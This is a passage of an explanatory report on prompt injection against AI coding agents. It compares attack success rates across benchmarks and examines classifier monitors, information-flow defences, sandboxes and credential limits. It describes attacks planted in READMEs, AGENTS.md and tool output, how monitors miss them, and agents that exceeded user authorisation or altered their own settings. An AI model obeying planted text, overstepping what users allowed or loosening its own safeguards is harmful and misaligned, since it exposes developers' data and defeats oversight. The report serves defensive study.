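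All the agents in CIPR could act without approval. Requiring a person to approve each command might have stopped some of the attacks, though someone who has just asked an agent to run the tests will probably approve the command that runs them. The attacker's only goal was to steal a file. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether agents would be more suspicious of code that deletes things, or less suspicious of code that makes a small change to the product.

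### A test with live accounts

Many benchmarks simulate the agent's surroundings, but *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested the personal agent OpenClaw on a virtual machine with working email, chat and other accounts created for the test. The study ran 169 attacks against the agent with each of five models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks arrived through group chats, email, files on the machine, public code repositories and online tutorials. Between 10.7 and 29.6 percent succeeded, depending on the model.

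Those totals combine attack routes with very different success rates. All 15 group-chat attacks worked on every model. The most resistant model's rate of 10.7 percent corresponds to 18 successes out of 169, so only about three of the other 154 attacks worked on it. About 35 of those 154 worked on the least resistant model. A developer who doesn't connect an agent to a group chat would therefore face a much lower rate with the most resistant model, but not with the least resistant. Attacks through repositories also often succeeded, but there were only four per model, so their success rate is very uncertain.

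### What Anthropic reports about newer models

AI developers often publish a system card, a document with safety test results, when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, includes results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with model developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. The benchmark began with a public competition in which people tried to mislead AI agents. Gray Swan selected 1,130 competition attacks that tended to work on more than one model and used them in 28 scenarios involving coding, other tools or control of a computer through its screen.

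A single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the figures were 3.1 and 20.0 percent. The lowest attack success rate within 15 attempts for a model from another company was 16.5 percent, for Meta's Muse Spark.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, uses a larger version of the benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

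| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The strongest model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2 percent within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent.

The attack success rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts more than doubled between July and September, but the two tests used different attacks and scenarios, and the later one also sent some requests to an older model. Figures from different cards therefore can't be compared, even for the same model. Gemini 3.7 Flash's 9.2 percent and Muse Spark's 16.5 percent can't be compared either, because they come from different versions of the benchmark.

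Coding was one of the safer settings for Fable 5.1. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 0.3 percent of the time in coding scenarios and 4.1 percent of the time when the model controlled a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts, but 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded in a graphical interface. In LivePI, which also tested Opus 4.6, at least 10.7 percent of attacks succeeded against every model. An agent that resists every attack in a coding test may therefore still be vulnerable when it also reads its owner's messages.

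Anthropic has an interest in these comparisons and chose which benchmark to publish, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Gray Swan tested Claude without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection, while other companies' services may have included theirs. If anything, that should put Claude at a disadvantage. The comparisons date from July and September 2026, so newer models may rank differently.

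### What repeated attempts do to a small percentage

An attacker can try more than once, which raises the chance of success above the 0.2 percent rate for a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 15 attempts at 0.2 percent, the chance is 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0 percent. Anthropic reports 2.0 percent for Opus 5.

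Rounding accounts for some of the gap. The true rate for one attempt could be as low as 0.15 percent, which would give 2.2 percent after 15 attempts. The rest is probably because the attempts aren't independent. Some scenarios are easier to attack than others, and repeated attempts on a difficult one mostly fail.

Suppose that attacks succeed 6 percent of the time in one scenario out of 30 and never in the other 29. A single attempt in a randomly chosen scenario then succeeds 0.2 percent of the time. With 15 attempts, the attacker has a 60 percent chance in the weak scenario and no chance in the others, so the average across all 30 is 2.0 percent. The real scenarios won't divide so neatly, but a split like this is enough to produce the reported figure.

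If this explanation is right, the gap should be wider for models on which attacks succeed more often, because repeated attempts then add more successes in scenarios where an attack has already worked. The published figures fit this prediction.

| Model and test | One attempt | 15 attempts if independent | 15 attempts as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
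| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, September | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

Fable 5.1 seems to be an exception, but its reported rates almost exactly match those expected from independent attempts. Anthropic counted five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, or 0.07 percent, which the card rounds up to 0.1. At 0.07 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success would be 0.7 percent after ten independent attempts and about 1.0 percent after 15, as reported. With only five successes, though, a few more or fewer would change the result considerably.

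The assumption that attempts are independent fails badly at higher success rates. In a graphical interface, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, which would make at least one success almost certain within 200 independent attempts. The reported figure was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards on, so some scenarios evidently resisted every attempt.

A single developer may never encounter a planted instruction, but an attacker who puts one in a popular package may get thousands of attempts with no extra work, and doesn't care which developer it works on. If 1,000 agents read the file and each has an independent 0.2 percent chance of following the instruction, the attacker can expect about two victims. If the agents are all the same product doing similar work, the result could be closer to all or none of them following it, because text that misleads one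 will probably mislead many.

### Why attackers who adapt get different results

The Gray Swan benchmark is a fixed test, meaning its list of attacks is set before the test begins. Fixed tests are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but a real attacker can try attacks that aren't on the list. Anthropic warns in its July card that such tests can create a false sense of security.

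An adaptive attacker uses the results of earlier attempts to improve the next one. Gray Swan has built an automated one called Shade. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. For the September card, Gray Swan also used a stronger version that had trained for longer on more varied attacks. The last column shows results with the addition of Anthropic's probes, which check tool output for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

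| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

In the September card, a single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.4 percent of the time on the fixed benchmark, 2.7 percent with the older attacker and 90.9 percent with the stronger one. Both attackers were tested on the same scenarios, which weren't identical to the benchmark's. Opus 5 looked secure against the older attacker mainly because that attacker was too weak.

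Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive because a real attacker wouldn't know the exact target and would risk discovery with every attempt. That reasoning is fair for an attack on one company's private system, but less convincing for coding agents that are sold to the public. An attacker can install Codex or Claude Code, practise in private for as long as necessary and publish only the version that works. The file in the Downloads folder was written for Codex, so at least one attacker has targeted a specific product.

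The fixed benchmark is probably the better guide to how often attacks succeed when attackers copy known methods, and the adaptive benchmark is probably better when they prepare carefully for a particular product. Neither measures how many attackers of each kind a developer will encounter.

The results for Fable 5.1 include answers from the older Claude Opus 4.8, which receives any request in which a separate classifier detects certain cybersecurity content. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64 percent of the requests, and every successful attack came from those answers. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

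That doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the classifier decided which requests reached it and may have left it the weaker attacks. Shade had also practised on earlier Claude models, which may have given it an advantage against Opus 4.8. The combined rate of 56.9 percent is the relevant one for developers, who get whichever model answers. The classifier is meant to prevent the misuse of a model for hacking, but it seems to have increased the risk from planted instructions. Anthropic says it is working on how these classifiers interact.

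The probes reduced Fable 5.1's rate to 12.8 percent, the lowest of the four models. But with 200 attempts, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. The probes would therefore protect many developers who encounter a planted instruction once, but they did little to stop an attacker who could keep trying.

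## Can agents be made to separate information from instructions?

Language models can't keep instructions and data apart, and AI companies and researchers try to make up for this in two ways. One is to improve the judgement of the model, or of a second model that checks its work. The other is to use ordinary software outside the model to control what an agent may do once it has read untrusted text. Better judgement has made successful attacks rare in some tests, but it can't guarantee that every attack will fail. Outside software can block certain actions altogether, but agents usually finish less work under it, and someone still has to decide whose text to trust.

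### Training models to rank their sources

Vendors teach a model the role hierarchy with examples in which a tool's output conflicts with the user's request. A web page might contain an order that the user never gave, for example, and the model learns to carry on with the user's task. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training makes models more robust but leaves them vulnerable to attackers who adapt. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) explains that the vulnerability remains because the model still makes a probabilistic decision about whether a piece of text is an instruction.

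Training does have the practical advantage of not restricting what the agent can read or do, so a well-trained model can follow the build steps in a stranger's README and ignore a request for credentials in the same file. Security rules in an instruction file also rely on the model's judgement, and the ones Zhu and colleagues tested produced more warnings but little protection.

A company can also add a classifier, a model that sorts content or actions into categories such as safe and risky. Unlike the agent, it has no other task that could interfere with the sorting.

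### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode lets Claude Code work without asking the developer to approve each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks. One is a probe that scans the text of a file the agent opens before that text enters the agent's context. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, such as an instruction to send the project's credentials to an outside address, the agent still receives it, but the probe adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to what the user asked for.

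If the agent tries to send the credentials anyway, a second classifier judges that action before it happens. This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the files the agent has read or the agent's own explanations, so neither the planted text nor a misled agent's arguments can sway it directly. It can still catch the attempt, because sending credentials to an unknown address looks wrong whatever prompted it. However, the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

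The classifier works in two stages to save time. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, then reasons through only the actions it has flagged. In Anthropic's tests on ordinary work, the quick stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of actions, and the reasoning stage reduced this to 0.4 percent. But in a set of invented attempts to send data out, adding the reasoning stage raised the share that the classifier missed from 1.8 to 5.7 percent.

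The classifier does not check file reads or edits inside the project, though people can review the edits through version control. By default, it trusts only the repository the agent is working in. For example, its rules block running code from outside repositories, but they allow installing packages that the project already lists. Few projects would work without that exception, but because of it, auto mode does not replace checking dependencies.

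When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If it is running from a script with nobody to ask, it stops.

### What Anthropic's tests found

The first three results in this table come from an early version of auto mode, whose classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The others come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

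| Test | Result for auto mode |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 overeager actions from real sessions | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands, also shown to human testers | Missed 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Missed 7% |
| 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten attempts each | No successful attacks |

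The 17 percent is the least flattering figure, and Anthropic calls it "the honest number". It is imprecise because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The agent took these actions while trying to help, not because of an attack, and went further than the user had authorised, for instance by overwriting shared history when asked to tidy up a pull request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

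Human testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. A research vendor paid 1,053 people to do coding work and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed, so adding a human reviewer to auto mode would hardly have changed the total. The testers' block rate also fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 prompts.

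The testers weren't risking their own files, so a developer working on a real project would presumably take more care. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to show that people can safely stop approving each step. But its usage data is consistent with the test results. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People seem able to judge a plan, but much less able to judge a command after seeing many others that day.

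Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode and shared some of its successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Apollo tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12 to 7 percent overall. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

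### What zero successes can prove

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios without showing them to Anthropic and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

Zero successes don't prove that the true rate is zero. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

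*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 720 attempts, this gives 0.42 percent. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one success.

The ten attempts at a scenario aren't independent, though. In the extreme case, an attack either always works in a scenario or never does, so nine of the ten attempts add no information and the test has only 72 independent results. The upper bound then becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or 4.1 percent, about ten times as high.

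For example, suppose the attack always works in 3 percent of scenarios and never works in the rest. A random sample of 72 scenarios would include none of the vulnerable ones about 11 percent of the time, and Trajectory Labs would then have reported 0 successes in 720 attempts. Real attempts are partly independent, so the test supports an upper bound on the success rate of between 0.4 and 4 percent for a given model.

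Even that bound covers only attacks like the ones tested. Those attacks were tuned for Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. They also reached the agents through a browser connection, whereas the planted files in this report mostly arrive in a project. Gray Swan's stronger attacker sometimes got past Anthropic's probes in coding scenarios.

The Trajectory Labs test also provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average without it. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Even if auto mode made no difference, a second round of 2,160 attempts would produce no successes about one time in seven.

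OpenAI's results are better evidence that an automatic reviewer can help. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent when Codex's own reviewer checked the actions. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published, so the gap between the companies may have changed.

The developer and blogger Simon Willison called Anthropic's statements about prompt injection "big claims" that he would love to believe. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside researcher who later got past auto mode.

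The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. These results don't remove that doubt, because a classifier is also a model making uncertain judgements. Liu and colleagues expect filtering to remain fragile until coding assistants are built to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The centre doubts that a model can ever make that separation reliably, but this doesn't settle what the software around the model can enforce.

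### CaMeL, FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity

In 2023 Willison proposed using two models. One plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. The other reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so it can't act on instructions planted there. It is hard to pass useful information from the second model to the first without also passing on the planted instructions. Three systems from 2025 handle this problem in different ways.

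CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, writes the whole plan before it reads any untrusted data. Suppose a user asks to send the notes of a meeting to everyone who attended. CaMeL turns the request into a short program that fetches the notes, extracts the names and sends the message. If the notes contain an instruction to delete some files, it can't add that step to the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, explains that untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing alternatives runs, but can't add a new one.

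A fixed plan suits predictable tasks but not debugging, where a programmer often doesn't know the next step until the last one has failed. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which proposes a rival design, says that CaMeL also needs its own Python interpreter and doesn't let agents define their own functions.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. If the user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of three emails, a separate model without tools writes the summary, and the planning model sends it without reading it. An instruction planted in the emails could distort the summary but couldn't change who receives it.

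When the planner needs to know what a text contains, FIDES can restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. An attacker might cause a wrong answer but couldn't fit a new instruction into it.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) uses a similar split between a trusted and an untrusted agent. In one example, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation instructions and install it, and the agent finds a README in a fake repository. The user has asked the agent to follow a stranger's text, so hiding that text from the trusted agent would make the task impossible. Prompt Flow Integrity shows the user the instructions and their source, and continues only if the user trusts them.

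That is probably the right moment to ask, but it returns the decision to a person. The testers in Anthropic's study blocked only about 17 percent of dangerous commands, even early in a session. However, they may not have been shown where the commands came from, and people might pay more attention to a system that rarely interrupts them.

| System | Test | Successful attacks | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
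| CaMeL, as measured by Hu and colleagues | AgentDojo | 0% | 30.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for an unprotected agent |
| FIDES | AgentDojo | None, with suitable policies | 6.3% less than a basic agent, with policy checks off |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | AgentDojo | None | 55.67% of tasks completed securely, compared with 27.84% for an ordinary agent |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | AgentBench OS | None | 67.79% completed securely, compared with 2.63% |

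The last column mixes different measures, so it can't be used to rank the systems. Hu and colleagues allowed CaMeL fewer retries than usual to save computing time, and they note that its developers reported about 35 percent. The 6.3 percent for FIDES is the loss from its extra machinery alone. Attacks also got through FIDES when the policy checks were off, so a user who wants the protection has to give up whatever work the policies block. When policies applied to both, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent with the model GPT-4o, and 16 percent more with o1.

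AgentDojo simulates office work such as email, banking and travel bookings. AgentBench OS is closer to programming because its tasks involve operating system commands, but neither benchmark includes repairing a real project.

### How a README changes what the agent may do

FIDES uses information-flow control, in which software attaches labels to data and checks them before an action. One label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data (trusted or untrusted), and another records who may read it (public or private).

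Suppose a developer asks an agent whether an unfamiliar library would suit the team's project. The agent reads the team's design notes and then the library's README. Under a policy modeled on one that Kim and colleagues use in Flowsh, the agent may contact an outside server if everything it has read is trusted, or if everything it has read is public.

| What the agent reads | Label of that text | Label of everything so far | May it contact an outside server? |
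|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | Yes |
| The team's design notes | Trusted, private | Trusted, private | Yes, because no outsider could have prompted it |
| The stranger's README | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, private | Only with the user's approval |

After the third step, the agent has data worth stealing and has read text that an attacker may have written, so the system blocks the connection without checking the README for an attack. Clever wording doesn't help an attacker get past the block, because no model evaluates the wording. The system also blocks the connection when the README is harmless, so even a harmless search for the library's latest version would then need approval.

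In the third column, a result is only as trusted as its least trusted input. Combining trusted text with even a little untrusted text therefore gives an untrusted result. Privacy works similarly. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one file, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

The rule has to hold at every step, including inside tools that the agent trusts. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested this on a small coding assistant with a false claim that its project had switched to another database. With an ordinary memory, the assistant accepted the claim every time. With a memory that gave web content a low trust label, it never did. But when the claim came through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's text, the assistant accepted it every time, even with the labelled memory. The attack stopped working only when the claim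 kept its original low label. This protection also made the assistant reject a correct update from a source with a low label.

### Versions tested on coding

Three systems from 2026 apply these ideas to programming.

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, which limits permissions instead of labelling data. Before an agent reads any file contents, CapScope uses the developer's request and the list of file names to decide which files and commands the task will need. It then divides these permissions among several agents. The agent that runs the tests can't edit source code, even if the test output contains a planted instruction to do so. The agent that repairs the code can edit it but is less exposed to the test output.

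In Twin Agent, one agent reads a bug report from a stranger and another repairs the code. The first agent can pass the second hints of at most 100 characters, and a detector screens each one. Hu and colleagues assume that an attack that works on a strong model won't fit in such a short message.

Flowsh adds trust labels to the shell, the program through which agents run commands. A single command can start many programs, so nobody can reliably predict its effects. Flowsh therefore records which files and servers a command actually uses. It applies file changes only after the command has finished, and only if the labels allow them. It checks each network request before sending it.

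| System | Attacks that worked, without and with protection | Coding tasks completed, without and with protection |
|---|---|---|
| CapScope | 47 and 3 of 75 | 72 and 68 of 75 |
| Twin Agent | 97.0% and 0% | 61.2% and 62.5% |
| Flowsh | 51 of 51 and 0 of 40, in separate office and coding tasks | 77.9% and 61.8%, with nobody to give approval |

Twin Agent's result looks the best, since it didn't reduce the number of tasks completed. When Hu and colleagues allowed no hints, the repairing agent fixed nothing, because it hadn't been told what the bug was. Hints of a few words at a time restored normal performance, at about twice the price per task. When the researchers took over the reading agent completely and optimised its hints, 4.7 percent of attacks still worked. Twin Agent also treats only the bug report as untrusted. The repairing agent reads the repository directly, so this version wouldn't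 stop an instruction planted in a README or a source file.

CapScope dealt with planted files. When all the agents instead shared one strict policy, 33 of 75 attacks still got through, so most of the improvement came from dividing the permissions among them. The average protected run took more than twice as long as an unprotected one, partly because misled agents kept retrying actions that CapScope had refused. The test used five small Python projects and one inexpensive model, qwen3.5-flash. CapScope also isn't designed to keep data secret, so an agent could still leak data through an action it is allowed to take.

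Flowsh faced the hardest attacks. Once planted text reached the model, the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model produced, so the result doesn't depend on the model's ability to resist. By the earlier formula, 0 successes in 40 runs would support an upper bound of only about 7 percent on the attack success rate. But the main argument for Flowsh is its design, which blocks a forbidden action whatever the model produces. The runs check that the program works as intended. A mistake in the program or its labels could still let an attack through.

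How many tasks Flowsh can complete depends heavily on whether someone is available to approve exceptions. With an ideal approver who never made a mistake, it completed 67.8 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, compared with 77.5 percent for an agent with almost no restrictions. Flowsh needed about 0.4 approvals per completed task, whereas asking about every action that might be unsafe took 9.7. In 39 of 45 attacks, Flowsh's first request for approval was about the attack itself. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether real people would make better decisions with so few requests.

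### Whose text counts as an instruction?

These results depend on which data was labeled trusted. For Terminal-Bench, the researchers marked all the task files as trusted, so the 61.8 percent score measures how Flowsh performs on a project the developer already trusts. In the separate office and coding tasks, with nobody to approve exceptions, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data but just 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Work on a stranger's repository would be more like those 33 runs.

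A coding agent has to follow some of the text it reads, whereas an email assistant can treat every incoming message as information. The note about headings in AGENTS.md, for example, is useless unless the agent follows it. If the system labels that file trusted, whoever wrote it can direct the agent. Labeling it untrusted means that every session that loads the file starts with the lowest trust label, and the agent soon needs approval for ordinary work.

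CapScope's three failures show how hard it is to separate information from instructions. All three were among the 15 attacks that used AGENTS.md, and none came through READMEs, skills, source comments or test output. The coordinating agent normally reads AGENTS.md before it divides up the work. Bouras and colleagues explain that text planted there can influence how the agent describes a subtask, and therefore which permissions the next agent receives. CapScope kept those permissions within the limit for the whole task, but the attack needed no permissions beyond that limit.

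A team could label files as trusted based on their folder, their author or a review. Labelling by folder fails when a maintainer switches a trusted folder to a stranger's proposed version. Labelling by author handles that case, but it would have marked the files that Miasma added with stolen credentials as trusted. The team could instead require a second person to review each change to AGENTS.md before labelling it as trusted. This would protect against one stolen account if the reviewer noticed the problem, but it would delay every change to the team's own rules.

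Material from outside the project raises the same question. Flowsh gives one label to everything from a given server, so a team has to trust all of GitHub or none of it. In the tests, its designers marked package registries as trusted, presumably because agents install packages all the time. Flowsh would therefore have labeled the altered axios versions as trusted. Marking the registries untrusted would avoid this, but an agent that had installed any package would then need approval to send private data anywhere that wasn't cleared to receive it.

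## How can developers limit what a misled agent can do?

No training method or classifier stops every planted instruction, so developers should plan for some to succeed. The harm then depends mostly on which files, credentials and other computers the agent can reach. Developers can limit this access without recognising the attack. After reading Anthropic's results for auto mode, Willison wrote in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that he wanted to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

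### Sandboxes on the developer's own machine

Suppose an agent runs a project's tests, and one of them tries to change a file in the developer's home folder. A permission prompt appears before the command starts, and the developer may approve it because running tests looks harmless. If the command runs in a sandbox, the operating system still blocks the change.

A sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. As Anthropic explains, a misled agent with unrestricted network access could send out any private keys it can read. With unrestricted file access, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

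Codex and Claude Code both include a sandbox, but their defaults differ. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's sandbox is on by default. Commands in it can write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and they have no network access unless the user allows it.

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. When on, it limits writing to files in much the same way, and commands normally need approval to contact a new address. But by default, commands can still read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Anthropic doesn't supply a list of credentials to block, so users have to list them or block reading outside the project.

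Some users may think they have a sandbox when they don't. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, and on Linux it needs extra software. If that software is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default. Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by asking Claude to create a file in the home folder, which should fail if the sandbox is working. Typing the command into the session isn't a good test, because commands typed by the user usually run outside the sandbox.

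Sandboxes also break some ordinary tools. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and most database clients can't connect from inside it, even to an address the user has allowed. Users can exempt a tool, but it then runs with their full access. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may also retry it outside. The user normally has to approve the retry, but if an existing rule allows the command, it runs without a prompt. A stricter setting prevents these retries.

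Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". OpenAI faced the same problem when it built Codex's sandbox for Windows, because tight limits on write access would have meant constant requests for approval.

### Why a sandbox may not cover everything

Claude Code's sandbox covers the shell commands the model requests and any programs those commands start. The harness starts other programs itself, including hooks and local tool servers, and these run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. The hooks that Mini Shai-Hulud added to developers' settings would therefore have run outside the sandbox. The Git flaws Manifold reported had a similar cause, since the agent's own start-up check ran Git.

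Claude's built-in file tools also work outside the sandbox and follow permission rules instead. If a user blocks a folder only in the sandbox settings, Claude can still open its files with these tools. A University of Vermont guide therefore lists what permission rules cover separately from what the sandbox covers.

A sandbox works only if every action that matters passes through it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes another agent, IronClaw, that isolates the tools it calls directly but not those it reaches through an MCP server.

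Developers can fix this by running the whole agent, including its hooks and tool servers, inside the boundary. Anthropic compares several ways to do this and warns that the command sandbox alone isn't enough for unattended work.

| Setup | What it isolates | What the agent can still reach | Main inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command sandbox | Shell commands and the programs they start | Most of the computer, through hooks, tool servers and file tools | Some tools fail |
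| Sandbox around the whole agent | Hooks, tool servers and file tools as well | Folders and addresses the user allows | The user must configure access first, and Anthropic's version is still a preview |
| Container | The whole agent, in a separate environment on the same operating system kernel | The shared project folder, and any credentials and addresses available inside | Someone must maintain the container and its firewall |
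| Virtual machine | The whole agent, with its own kernel | Whatever the user copies or shares into it | More setup, and a separate system to maintain |
| Vendor's cloud session | The whole agent, on the vendor's machine | The repository and allowed addresses | The project leaves the developer's computer |

Anthropic and OpenAI give different advice about development containers, which are managed by an editor and share the project folder with the developer's machine. Anthropic says a container with a strict firewall is suitable for running Claude Code without permission prompts. OpenAI's example also has a firewall, but OpenAI warns that if Codex's own sandbox is off, a malicious project could send out anything in the container, including Codex's login. It recommends this setup only for trusted repositories.

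OpenAI's caution seems right for a stranger's project, because the firewall has to allow some connections and the container usually holds at least one credential. Anthropic acknowledges that any setup with network access can leak data the agent can read.

None of these setups protects the project's own code, which the agent needs to change. If the developer later runs that code on the laptop, it runs outside the sandbox.

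### Limiting network access

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises allowing connections only to approved addresses. OpenAI runs Codex this way internally and requires approval for unfamiliar addresses. But when Codex users turn on network access for commands, those commands can contact any address unless the user also turns on a separate filter.

An approved address isn't always safe, because an attacker may have an account there too. If a team allows access to GitHub for its own repositories, a misled agent could also send data to a stranger's repository. Willison describes a January 2026 case involving Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general work. Cowork could contact only a short list of addresses, but the list included Anthropic's own service. Researchers showed that planted instructions could make Cowork upload files to an attacker's account there.

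Blocking all connections would prevent such leaks, but most projects have to download packages. Codex's cloud version therefore installs dependencies with network access, then removes any secrets the user has configured and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from a misled agent, but not from a malicious package that runs its code during installation, when both the secrets and the network are available.

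### Limiting credentials

An attacker can't steal a credential that the agent's machine doesn't have. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the user's GitHub token stays outside the virtual machine, and the agent gets a more limited credential for the repository. Claude Code can do something similar on a laptop by giving commands a placeholder. A program outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real credential when a command contacts an address the user has chosen. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks access to credential files instead.

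Hiding a credential prevents theft but not misuse, because a misled agent that can publish packages through a placeholder can still publish a bad package. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder may take. An agent that fixes bugs might need permission to propose changes to one repository, but it doesn't need permission to publish the product.

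Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. UNC6780 sells the credentials it steals, and a token that expires after an hour is worth little to a buyer the following week. Expiry helps less against a worm such as Miasma, which can use a token as soon as it finds one.

Separate accounts can also limit the damage. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that someone who steals the credentials can't reach the real product or run up a large bill. A second user account on the laptop can keep the agent out of the developer's personal files.

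### Protecting the agent's own settings

An agent that can change its own settings, as Codex did in the Downloads case, may be able to remove the limits on its next session.

Both vendors therefore protect some files even inside folders where the agent can write. Codex's sandbox makes a project's Git folder and Codex configuration folder read-only. Claude Code's sandbox prevents commands from changing Claude Code's settings, skills, hooks and list of tool servers, or the editor's settings folders. Ordinary Git operations can fail when they need to replace a protected file, and the user then has to approve a retry outside the sandbox or run the operation by hand.

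Neither vendor's list of protected files names a project's AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Developers often want agents to update these files, which is a reason to leave them writable. But the malicious library in NVIDIA's test changed AGENTS.md, so developers should check any change to either file before starting another session.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

To check quickly whether a setup could leak data, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, asks whether the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three could follow a planted instruction to send the data to an attacker, but removing any one of them prevents this.

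Coding agents usually need private code and often read text written by strangers, so outside communication tends to be the easiest of the three to remove. Willison distrusts products that only detect attacks, because even if they stop 99 percent, attackers will look for the 1 percent that get through.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. In any one session, an agent should do no more than two of the following:

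- process untrustworthy input
- access private data or sensitive systems
- change things or communicate externally

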